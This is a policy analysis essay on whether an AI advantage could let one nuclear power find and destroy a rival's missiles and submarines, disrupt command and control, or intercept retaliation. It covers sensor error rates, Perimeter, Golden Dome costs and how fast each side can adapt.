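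Better pattern recognition might cut false alarms tenfold without missing any more submarines. That would still leave 30 false alarms for every 5 real detections, or 720 false alarms a day if the sensors swept the area every hour. The attacker could also reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it would then miss more submarines. If a submarine is quieter than the random variations in the background noise, no setting will make both false alarms and missed submarines rare.

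The errors also make it harder to follow a submarine once the attacker has found it. Tracking software links detections into a path, and it can easily link false detections into a convincing path for a submarine that isn't there. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. More capable AI could come closer to this limit but could not get past it without better sensor data.

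A second kind of sensor would help much more. If it has the same error rates as the first, and the attacker believes only alarms that both sensors raise, false alarms fall from 300 per sweep to 3, while the chance of detecting each submarine falls only to 90 per cent. AI combines different kinds of data well, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

But the chance of detecting all five submarines in a sweep would be only 60 per cent, and the calculation assumes that the two sensors cover the same water and that their errors are unrelated. A decoy that imitated both a submarine's sound and its magnetic field would fool both.

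### American tracking in the Cold War

The United States once solved much of this problem. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the missiles on Soviet submarines could not reach America from home waters. To get within range, many of the submarines had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had laid hydrophones on the seabed as part of its Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). Soviet submarines were noisy, and at certain depths the ocean traps sound in a layer that carries it for hundreds of kilometres.

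SOSUS could locate a submarine only roughly. According to Finabel (2026), such a system could, at its peak, place one within a radius of about 97 km, an area of nearly 30,000 square km. Aircraft then dropped floating hydrophones and used magnetic detectors to narrow the search, and attack submarines followed the target.

In the 1980s, longer-range missiles let the Soviet navy keep its submarines in protected waters near home, called bastions. These waters were often too shallow for sound to travel long distances. The United States responded by towing hydrophone arrays behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." He said that when Soviet missile submarines were at sea, an American submarine was following them.

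A submarine force can therefore be vulnerable for years while its owner still depends on it. But the American success relied on an unusual combination of noisy targets, favourable geography and a large fleet. In 1985 the United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific, almost twice as many as in 2022. Even with this success, the United States could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, because the Soviets also had more than a thousand missiles in silos.

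The Soviet Union and then Russia made their submarines much quieter. An American general said in 2021 that Russia's newest attack submarines were nearly as quiet as America's, and its newer missile submarines may be only slightly noisier. Chinese submarines are louder, but a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy could not be highly certain of finding them after a crisis began. He concluded that the navy should follow every one from the time it leaves port.

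### Protected home waters

Russia and China still keep their missile submarines in bastions. These are much smaller than the tens of millions of square kilometers open to American submarines, but an attacker must search them among hostile ships, aircraft and sensors. China announced in 2017 that it would spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Russia has been installing a seabed system called Harmony in the Arctic.

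The longer an attack submarine searches, the greater its risk of being found. Stefanick compares two random searches, one by the attacker for the missile submarine and one by the defender for the attacker. If the defender detects intruders at rate a and an intruder detects the missile submarine at rate b, the chance that the defender succeeds first is a/(a + b). If a is three times b, the defender finds the intruder first in three cases out of four. The defender can raise a by adding cheap sensors to the seabed, while the attacker has to send in more submarines to raise b.

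If an attacker starts following a missile submarine, the submarine can lead the pursuer past friendly sensors, a tactic known during the Cold War as "delousing". The defender can also use active sonar freely in its own waters, since it doesn't need to hide there, and can lay remotely controlled mines.

Decoys can be simple. A navy can record one of its submarines and play the recording through an underwater loudspeaker. At long range in shallow water, the sound loses many of the details that would reveal it as a recording. A Russian design bureau has advertised the Surrogat, an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and has a range of 1,400 km, though it is unclear whether the Russian navy has a working version. Jamming can also hide real signals or create false ones, on both sonar and radar satellites.

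### What AI would add

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might track submarines using existing methods. It could filter faint signals out of noise, run patrols of autonomous underwater drones, and combine data from sonar, magnetic detectors, radar satellites and intercepted communications. He doubts this would be enough, but he thinks a state could, for periods, feel more confident of finding its rival's submarines.

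The evidence so far suggests that AI improves existing sensors without transforming them. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only applying AI to passive sonar could improve detection. Sanchez calls this improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

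Stefanick reads the technical literature similarly. Neural networks do best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics, and even then they perform worse as the signal weakens. They also need training data. A navy that listens to its own waters all year, and knows where its own submarines are, can collect much better data than a distant rival. AI may therefore help Russia and China protect their bastions at least as much as it helps the United States search them.

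Underwater drones would benefit more obviously from AI, because they must operate alone for long periods. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that they endanger missile submarines. They are cheaper than attack submarines and faster to build. But AI cannot supply their energy. A Chinese study calculated that a large drone with an advanced hydrogen and oxygen power system could travel about 2,780 km at 5 knots. It could follow a slow submarine for roughly 12 days, whereas a nuclear submarine can stay at sea for months.

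The attacker could use a relay of drones, each handing the submarine over to the next. Stefanick calculates that this would take about 100,000 drones across 10 million square km of open ocean, because another drone must always be within 10 km to receive the signal. Many more would be in transit or under repair. If drones could signal secretly over 20 km, the number would fall to about 25,000, but the submarine might detect a signal loud enough to carry even 10 km.

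Winter-Levy mentions that, instead of searching the ocean, an attacker might use AI to hack the systems that a navy uses to track and communicate with its own submarines. If those systems recorded the submarines' positions, quieter submarines and decoys would not help. A navy can limit this danger by letting captains choose their own routes within a large patrol area, so that even headquarters does not know exactly where the submarines are.

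Pimpale is the most optimistic about detection, but agrees that no single method would be enough. A state with a sufficient AI lead might combine all the methods and build a surveillance system in two to four years. Much of the work is software, which AI can improve quickly, and a new satellite might take only a year or two. A new submarine would take at least five to seven years, so the defender could not redesign its fleet in time. Pimpale is much less sure that AI could speed up mass production, which depends on practical knowledge that factories rarely write down.

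Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond. He assumes that detection technology will improve on both sides at a similar pace, so his forecast would be much weaker if one side gained decades of progress in a few years. But Pimpale's comparison also omits the ways a defender can respond to a new sensor without building a new submarine. It can order its existing submarines to go slower or deeper, and it can buy decoys and jammers, all of which would take much less than five years.

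They also disagree about whether the United States could keep a tracking system secret. Pimpale suggests that it could adapt the Starlink satellite network to work as a radar without alerting its rivals. Stefanick argues that a system able to track submarines across whole oceans would be highly visible, giving the other side time to prepare. Secrecy would help the attacker a great deal if it lasted, but a secret system would still have the same problem with deep, slow submarines.

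Briefly's *Billion-dollar coffins?*, a summary of a Guardian article, describes frequent recent announcements about detecting submarines, most from China and many speculative. The Guardian article suggests that submarines may become easy to detect only in some areas, such as coastal waters and contested shipping lanes under intense surveillance, while remote, deep areas stay hidden. American submarines would then be safer than Chinese or Russian ones, whose bastions are mostly near the coast, although China and Russia would be best placed to watch their own bastions.

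All of these judgements rest on public information, and navies keep their real detection ranges secret. A government that learned to track its rival's submarines would have good reason to hide it. Jeremiah's interview about following the Soviet fleet, for example, appeared in a journal in 2005, 14 years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

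## Stopping the weapons that survive

An attacker that cannot find every mobile launcher and submarine can still try to limit retaliation by keeping launch orders from reaching the surviving crews or by shooting down the missiles they fire. In the formula R = N × s × c × p, blocking orders lowers c and interception lowers p. AI could help with both, but nuclear states have spent decades making sure their orders get through, and existing defences cannot reliably stop even a few intercontinental missiles.

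### From sensor to launch order

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists them as managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. In an attack, the work would run roughly as follows:

1. Satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and ground radars later pick up the approaching missiles.
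2. Officers judge whether the attack is real and how large it is.
3. The head of state hears their assessment, consults advisers and decides.
4. Commanders send out an order with codes that prove it is genuine.
5. Crews check the codes and fire.

An attacker could interfere at any step, but to prevent retaliation it would have to stop the order to every surviving weapon. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, writes that no current model or simulation can capture how the whole American system would behave in a real crisis. An attacker would know even less about its rival's system, so it could not be sure that cutting the links it had found would prevent retaliation.

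### Blinding the satellites

Amodei suggests that powerful AI might carry out a cyberattack on the satellites that detect nuclear launches. He worries about attacks on democracies' satellites, but a democracy with an AI lead could try the same against Russia or China.

The victim would lose part of its warning time. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly 11,000 km. Satellites can detect it in the first few minutes, while its engines are burning. Ground radars can't detect it until it rises above their horizon, but they would still give some warning. A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in ten minutes, so the victim could lose all of its warning time.

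The lost time would matter most for missiles in silos and launchers still in their garrisons, since submarines at sea and dispersed launchers can fire later. A government whose satellites all failed at once would suspect an attack and might disperse its forces, so the attacker would have to blind the satellites just before the strike or without anyone noticing.

Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack a warning system outright. He considers it more realistic to use AI that is good at finding software flaws to confuse the system, slow it down or make officers trust it less. A few minutes of doubt might be enough for the attacker to destroy the silo missiles before they launch. But the defender can also use AI to find and repair the same flaws. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that American work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear communications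 has continued, even though nuclear uses of AI are a low priority for the Pentagon.

### Persuading the operators

Amodei also suggests that AI might run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons. But the attacker has to persuade nearly all of them. Suppose 20 crews survive a first strike, each with ten warheads, and the operation has a 90 per cent chance of persuading each crew to refuse to fire. On average, two crews will still fire, with 20 warheads between them. If the crews decide independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

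The attacker could not know in advance how many crews it had won over. A single officer who reported a strange message might expose the whole operation, and the armed forces could then replace the crews or restrict their outside contact. Crews who had just learned of a nuclear attack on their country would probably be much harder to persuade than in peacetime.

Political leaders and senior commanders are a more promising target because there are few of them. Shanahan warns that an adversary could fake audio or video of senior figures, or use language models to write disinformation that distorts warning indicators and even internal military messages. An attacker might hope to make a president hesitate for ten minutes, which would help against silo missiles, but the president would no longer doubt the attack once warheads had landed.

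### Delegated authority and Perimeter

Killing a country's leaders, or cutting them off from their forces, prevents retaliation only if nobody else can order it. Most nuclear states have prepared for this. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave some military commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

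The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in *Out of the Loop*, once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked. If the link was dead, the system passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

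Perimeter makes killing the leaders much less useful, because losing contact with them is one of the two conditions for handing over authority. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would also have to disable the sensors, the bunker or the bunker's links to the missile crews.

The commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. But it is not publicly known whether Russia keeps it switched on in peacetime, how far Russia has modernized it, or whether an official in a bunker still makes the final decision. This secrecy probably helps Russia, since an attacker would have to plan as if Perimeter worked.

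The Soviet Union wanted Perimeter to guarantee retaliation. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether automation could also make nuclear threats more believable. They extend Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. A computer programmed to launch does so without regard to the consequences, and a leader who switches it on gives up some freedom to back down.

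They tested this in survey experiments on British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public, after registering their predictions. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help with certain kinds of military action. The researchers randomly varied the warning. Some read an ambiguous threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons, while others read an explicit nuclear threat, with or without an automated launch system behind it.

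Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than ambiguous ones and made participants more willing to give in, whether or not Russia had automated them. Automation seemed to make the threats more credible or more effective in all three studies, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), a later article for a general audience, makes the stronger claim that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The earlier, more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

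Automated threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with ambiguous threats, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous and support military spending more strongly. The public also thought automated threats were more likely than other nuclear threats to lead to accidental nuclear use, though members of Parliament did not.

The experiments concern a threat to use nuclear weapons first, in support of an invasion. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is already much more credible, so automation would probably add less to it. The main value of automation would be to make retaliation possible after the leaders were dead. If Russia or China feared that American AI could break their chain of command, they would have a good reason to automate more of it.

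There are few public signs of this so far. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, though the agreement is not binding. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision-making. But a system like Perimeter does not need modern AI, and a government that built one for deterrence might reveal only part of it.

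### China's move towards launch on warning

China long planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later, so an attacker would have gained little by blinding its sensors. China's new silos and early-warning satellites are changing this, because missiles ready to fire could launch before an attacker's warheads arrive.

Suppose China has 200 loaded silos, and a strike that caught the missiles inside would destroy 99 per cent of them. Two missiles survive if the warning system fails, but China can launch all 200 if it works and the leaders decide in time. With a 90 per cent chance that China launches in time, the attacker should expect about 180 missiles from the silos. If AI helped cut that chance to 10 per cent, the attacker should still expect about 22.

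Launch on warning therefore makes China's sensors and communications much more tempting targets, but attacking them would not make a first strike safe. Even if the warning system failed completely, China would still have its mobile launchers, its submarines and any silos the attacker missed, leaving it no worse off than under its old plan. But launch on warning also raises the risk that a false alarm starts a war.

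### Three chances to intercept a missile

Once a crew has fired a missile, the attacker has to intercept it or its warheads in flight. The American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, divides the flight into three phases. The durations below are for a missile flying from North Korea to the United States.

| Phase | Duration | What helps the defence | What makes it hard |
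|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 3–5 minutes | The exhaust is bright, and the warheads and decoys are still on the missile | Interceptors must already be close to the launch site |
| Midcourse, in space | about 20–30 minutes | There may be time for several attempts | Decoys and debris travel with the warhead |
| Terminal, back in the atmosphere | less than a minute | Air slows light decoys more than warheads | Interceptors must be close to the target |

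Midcourse offers the most time, but decoys work best there. Space has no air to slow anything down, so a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. The missile also releases insulation, pieces of its booster and other debris. An attacker can make a decoy look like a warhead, or put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy.

Firing more interceptors at a warhead helps less when they can all fail for the same reason. If each has a 50 per cent chance of hitting and they fail independently, four have about a 94 per cent chance of stopping the warhead. But if the defence has mistaken a decoy for the warhead, all four will go after the decoy.

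Better recognition software could greatly reduce the number of interceptors a defence needs. Suppose 50 warheads arrive with nine decoys each, making 500 objects. A defence that cannot tell warheads from decoys, and fires two interceptors at each object, needs 1,000. If an AI system rejects 90 per cent of the decoys and 5 per cent of the warheads, about 93 objects remain, and the defence needs only 186 interceptors. But on average two or three warheads get through because the system mistook them for decoys. The system would also have to recognize decoys it had never seen, since Russia and China would keep their best ones secret.

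Aschenbrenner cites Israel's success against Iranian missiles in April 2024 as evidence for missile defence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that neither that success nor Israel's Iron Dome, which is said to stop 80 to 90 per cent of short-range rockets, is evidence that a national defence would work. An intercontinental warhead flies much faster than the Iranian missiles or the short-range rockets.

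Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which has interceptors in Alaska and California, is the only system built to defend US territory against intercontinental missiles. The American Physical Society reports that the United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years, and that no system has been shown to work against a realistic intercontinental attack. It concludes that American capabilities against an attack by one to ten North Korean missiles, without multiple or manoeuvring warheads, are low and will probably remain low for 15 years.

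The study leaves out Russia and China because defending against them would be much harder. Both are likely to have manoeuvring warheads and gliders designed to evade defences. They could also bypass a missile shield with cruise missiles or nuclear-armed underwater drones. The 15-year forecast dates from 2022 and was revised in 2025. It could prove too pessimistic if AI greatly speeds up engineering, but it is still strong evidence that the United States is far from having an effective missile defence.

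### Why orbital interceptors need large numbers

Hitting a missile during boost would avoid most of the decoy problem, but ground-based interceptors usually cannot get close enough because Chinese and Russian silos lie far inland. *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (Physics Today, 2003) reported that an American Physical Society study had found boost-phase defence virtually impossible in all but a few circumstances.

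Interceptors in orbit can pass over any country, and American planners have been interested in them since the Air Force's BAMBI programme of 1961. According to FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), the current plan is more or less a return to Brilliant Pebbles, a design from President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and spends nearly all of that time too far from any given launch site to reach a missile fired there. Suppose a missile burns for three minutes, and the defence takes one minute to detect it and fire. The interceptor then has two minutes to reach it. At 5 km per second it can travel 600 km, so it covers a circle of about 1.1 million square km, roughly 1/450 of the Earth's surface. If the interceptors are spread evenly, the defence needs about 450 in orbit to have an average of one in range.

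Real designs need more interceptors, because one shot may miss and an enemy may launch several missiles together. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) cites an estimate by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two in range of any point on Earth, enough for one missile. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, estimated that the United States would need 7,800 satellites to counter ten missiles launched almost at once. Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome could require 7,800 space interceptors* adds that this number allows two shots at each missile, from orbits 300 to 500 km up.

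The CBO figure works out to 780 satellites per missile. China has roughly 305 land-based intercontinental missiles that seem to have warheads. If it launched them all together from neighbouring areas, stopping them would take about 238,000 satellites at that rate. Defense One (2026) similarly estimated that stopping any number of missiles launched from anywhere would take tens or hundreds of thousands of satellites.

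An enemy can further increase the number of satellites needed by building missiles that burn faster. In the example above, a missile that burned for five minutes would give the interceptor four minutes to reach it, and the defence would need only about 113 satellites to have one in range. Cutting the burn to three minutes quadruples that number.

### How many get through two layers

A state can combine defences so that each layer attacks what the previous one missed. Suppose 50 warheads face two independent layers, each of which stops 80 per cent of what reaches it. On average, the first lets through 10 and the second lets through 2 of those. Each warhead has a 4 per cent chance of getting past both, so the chance of stopping all 50 is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require each layer to stop about 95.4 per cent of what reaches it.

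However, the layers may not be independent. If both rely on the same satellites to track the warheads, bad data could weaken both at once. If that cut each layer's success rate to 20 per cent, 32 of the 50 warheads would get through.

Missile defence looks much more useful after a first strike, because it then has fewer warheads to stop. If an attacker destroyed 99 per cent of China's silo missiles and 90 per cent of its mobile ones, as assumed earlier, about 21 warheads would survive on land. If crews received and carried out launch orders for 90 per cent of those, and the same two-layer defence worked as intended, fewer than one would get through on average, and the chance that none did would be about 46 per cent. This estimate leaves out submarines and assumes a defence far better than any that exists.

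A defence that could stop only ten missiles would therefore worry Chinese planners. It could do little against a full Chinese attack, but it might stop much of what survived an American first strike. CBO, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, wrote that the system's strategic effects are unclear because they depend on how an adversary judges it and responds. The American Physical Society observes that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately.

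### The cost-exchange ratio

Strategists compare offence and defence by the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much the defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptors needed to stop it cost $10 million, the ratio is 10 to 1 against the defence. The attacker can then overwhelm the defence by building more missiles, even if it is considerably poorer than the defender.

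Current estimates for orbital interceptors are far worse than that. CBO puts each satellite at $22 million, according to Forecast International's *Orbits, Budgets, and Absenteeism*. At that price, the first 7,800 would cost about $172 billion, or $17 billion for each of the ten missiles they could stop. The satellites would last about five years, so the United States would have to replace about 1,600 a year. Over 20 years, the interceptor layer would cost about $720 billion, or $72 billion per missile.

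China does not publish what its missiles cost. If one more missile, with its silo and warhead, cost $200 million to build and another $200 million to maintain for 20 years, the United States would have to spend 180 times as much as China to defend against it. A much richer country might accept that ratio against North Korea, which can afford few missiles, but not against China.

A first strike would improve the ratio for the United States. If American weapons could destroy 97 per cent of China's missiles before launch, China would have to build about 33 more for one more to survive. At the same prices, those missiles would cost China about $13 billion and intercepting the survivor would cost the United States $72 billion, so the ratio would fall to between 5 and 6 to 1. The United States would also have to pay for the weapons and sensors used in the strike. But China has to consider the strike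 and the interceptors together when it decides how many missiles it needs. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse the ratio by making interceptors much cheaper.

### Golden Dome at the end of 2026

President Trump ordered a national missile defence in January 2025 and soon named it Golden Dome. It is meant to combine sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in space. Trump first put its cost at $175 billion, and the Pentagon now puts it at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with the space-based interceptors accounting for 60 per cent.

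The two figures may describe different systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026) reported that CBO was asked to cost the president's order, not the Pentagon's plans, and that the Pentagon had repeatedly refused to brief it on those plans. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said of the estimate, "They're not estimating what we're building." The Office of Rep. Beyer's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on the Golden Dome Program* quoted him and complained that the Pentagon had not told CBO or the public what it was building. Harrison's projections run from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the space-based interceptors.

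The Pentagon may never produce those interceptors. Defense One reported that Guetlein told lawmakers the Pentagon would not produce space-based boost-phase interceptors if it could not do so affordably. A Golden Dome that stayed within $185 billion might therefore have few or none, and would then have to rely much more on midcourse interception, where decoys are the main problem.

The programme is also short of money. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reported that it received $24.4 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass extra spending on its own. The administration wanted almost all of the programme's next $17.5 billion to come the same way. In November, Senate appropriators cut the request and warned that relying on reconciliation threatened the programme, according to *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome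 request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides $9.4 billion for Golden Dome and a separate $32 billion for more interceptors of various kinds.

Testing has only begun. Mullick (2026), in *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*, reported in August that the two companies had completed ground tests. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *美国“金穹”反导系统首次测试成功* (2026), said that companies' early tests had involved sending sensor data to an interceptor and checking its engines, and that Guetlein expected them to test in space next. These tests do not show that an orbital interceptor can hit a missile. Sputnik also said that when Trump announced the design in May 2025, he expected the system to be in use before the end of his second term.

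China may be working on the same technology. Novelly (2026), in *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*, relayed a Reuters report that in October a Chinese satellite had fired a weapon at a missile launched from Earth. It is unclear whether the test succeeded, and the tracking company LeoLabs said it did not have enough evidence to link the satellite's movements to a test. The weapon could also attack satellites, and orbital interceptors would be obvious targets. If China destroyed the interceptors about to pass over its silos, it could open a gap in the defence just before it launched.

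### What AI would improve

AI would help missile defence most where the defender has plenty of data and very little time. It could combine readings from many sensors, distinguish warheads from decoys, and assign interceptors to targets. These tasks are hard for human operators when hundreds of objects are approaching at once.

Faster decisions could also reduce the number of satellites a constellation needs. In the earlier example, the defence took one minute to detect a missile and fire at it. If AI cut this to 20 seconds, each interceptor would have 160 seconds instead of 120 and could reach 800 km instead of 600. The defence would then need about 250 satellites to have one in range, 44 per cent fewer. But to save that time, the government would probably have to let software fire without waiting for a person to approve it. This is less dangerous than automating a nuclear launch, but a mistake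 could still destroy another country's space rocket.

Even if AI reduced the delay to zero, each interceptor could travel only 900 km during a three-minute burn, and the defence would still need about 200 satellites for one shot at one missile. Any further savings would require faster or cheaper interceptors. AI might help engineers design both, but someone would still have to build the satellites, launch them and replace them every five years.

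## Whether the side behind in AI can keep its deterrent

An AI lead could improve every method of attacking a nuclear force, but the leader would need time to build the weapons, and its rival could use that time to adapt. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is which side moves faster. If the leader turns AI progress into a military advantage before its rival can respond, the rival is vulnerable for a time.

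Let L be the years the leader takes to field a new capability, d the years before its rival notices the work, and F the years the rival then needs to field an answer. The rival is exposed for

W = d + F − L

years, and if W is zero or less it is never exposed. Suppose the leader takes three years to build a network of radar satellites. If the rival notices after one year and needs another year to build decoys, it is ready a year early. If its only answer were a new class of submarine that took six years to build, it would be exposed for four years.

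Software could leave a rival's deterrent vulnerable for longer because it is harder to detect. Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals might not notice if the United States became much better at analyzing intelligence it already collects, but would notice it filling the ocean with sensors. Suppose the leader takes six months to write software that finds mobile launchers. If the rival learns of the software two years after work on it began and takes another year to respond, its launchers are exposed for two and a half years.

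However, a cautious state can act before it has proof. China started building its three new silo fields in 2020, mainly because it feared what American weapons might be able to do.

### Why the laggard might lose

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence has survived partly because weapons improved slowly. If the United States had had a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, both sides would have been tempted to strike first. The essay predicts that automated military research will put the United States years or even centuries ahead of its rivals. Nuclear weapons would then only buy a rival time to make its retaliation more secure, it argues, and a rival without comparable AI could not use that time well enough to keep its deterrent.

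Whether the side behind in AI can keep its deterrent depends on how long the attacker can go on improving. If the attacker halves each year the share of launchers it misses, the defender must double its launchers each year to have the same number survive. By comparison, China's warhead stockpile took several years to double after 2019. A countermeasure that made the attacker miss five times as many launchers would cancel a little over two years of that improvement. But if the attacker's sensors reached a physical limit, as they might against deep, slow submarines, the defender could catch up permanently.

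Pimpale gives an economic reason to think the laggard would lose. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, without any progress in robotics, because so much of the cost is intellectual work. To support this, he examines the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace:

| Type of spending | Share of the total | What it pays for |
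|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers and analysis, plus test facilities, propellant and hardware |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Finance, law, contracts, compliance and business development |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, production engineers, materials and parts |

Parts could become cheaper too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its camera, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest covers the cost of research and testing, which the maker has to recover from a few sales. Pimpale expects even larger savings on military products, because they involve more paperwork and require staff with security clearances, while a government would have to clear an AI system only once.

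He also cites a 2021 study by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues, which placed aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. Exposure does not measure savings, though, and the accounts alone do not support a tenfold cut. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall to between 31 and 51 per cent of their present level, a twofold to threefold saving. A tenfold saving would also require the cost of revenues to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. A programme that built thousands of identical interceptors would probably spend a smaller share on research than these companies do, so it would save less by automating research.

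A tenfold saving could still turn the cost-exchange ratio in the defence's favour if the United States struck first. At the prices assumed earlier for orbital interceptors and Chinese missiles, the United States would have to spend about 180 times as much as China. If American costs fell tenfold and Chinese costs stayed the same, the ratio would be 18 to 1, still hopeless for the defence. But if the United States first destroyed 97 per cent of China's missiles on the ground, the same saving would cut the ratio from about 5.4 to 1 to about 0.5 to 1, and China could no longer restore its deterrent cheaply by building more missiles.

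That result is sensitive to its assumptions. With a threefold saving, the ratio after a first strike would still favour China, at 1.8 to 1. If American costs fell tenfold but AI also halved China's costs, the two sides would be roughly even. These figures also exclude American spending on the strike itself. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on a large saving, a highly successful first strike, and a rival whose own AI does little to reduce its costs.

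In OpenAI's thought experiment, undersea sensing research runs ten times faster from 2030. This would create a different problem for the side behind in AI, because submarines now under construction would still have most of their service lives ahead of them. A navy whose research continued at the old pace would fall nine years further behind every year, and one whose research ran five times faster than before would still fall five years further behind every year.

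But even with faster research, the leader would still have to lay sensors on the seabed. Pruet and colleagues write that nobody has the structures, culture or experience to cope with a century of military science every decade. This would be a problem for the leader's navy too. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates the technology.

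### What slows the leader down

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists several reasons why better AI may not quickly produce a decisive weapon. Engineers may need a lot of power and many slow, costly physical experiments. Armed forces have to fit the weapon into everything else they use, and it may fail outside the laboratory. Secrets may leak to the other side before the weapon is ready.

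Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could not test malware on a rival's nuclear command network, because the test might look like the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to test the malware on a model of the network, which would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system. Better software would also make little difference against some targets, such as certain command bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew exactly where they were.

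The table compares China's lag in AI with the time each side would need for some of the main projects. The figure for Golden Dome is the Trump administration's, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. The other hardware estimates are Pimpale's.

| What has to happen | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies match current American AI models | up to 9 months |
| A defender covers its patrol roads with mesh and fabric | months |
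| The leader builds a new satellite | 1–2 years |
| The United States builds Golden Dome | 3 years |
| A state with a large AI lead builds a system to track submarines | 2–4 years |
| A defender builds a new submarine | at least 5–7 years |

Experience suggests satellites are the easiest part to speed up. SpaceX announced its Starlink network in 2015, launched the first 60 satellites in May 2019 and had more than 3,000 in orbit by the end of 2022. AI might have shortened the four years of development more than the three and a half years of launches. By comparison, the US Navy ordered its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and planned to send it on patrol in about 2030. Slow shipbuilding hurts a defender that needs better submarines, but it also limits an attacker that needs more attack submarines to follow the defender's.

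### What a defender could do in the meantime

A threatened state could adapt in stages. It could change its submarine patrols and disperse its launchers immediately, add decoys, jammers and covered roads within months, and build more silos and launchers over several years. Each measure would only have to work until the next was ready.

Lalwani cited RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could also make military deception more effective. A state might use it to plan the movements of real and fake launchers so that they were as hard as possible to tell apart. It could also interfere with an attacker's training data. Winter-Levy suggested that a country that knew others were watching its missile tests could add misleading disturbances, so that a missile-defence system trained on those tests would learn the wrong patterns.

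Pimpale agrees that building more weapons would work in the short term but doubts that it would work for long, because each new silo could cost the defender more than the side ahead in AI would pay to defeat it. His argument is most convincing for expensive additions such as silos and submarines. It is less convincing for plywood or inflatable decoys, which cost very little, and for an order to patrol more slowly, which costs almost nothing.

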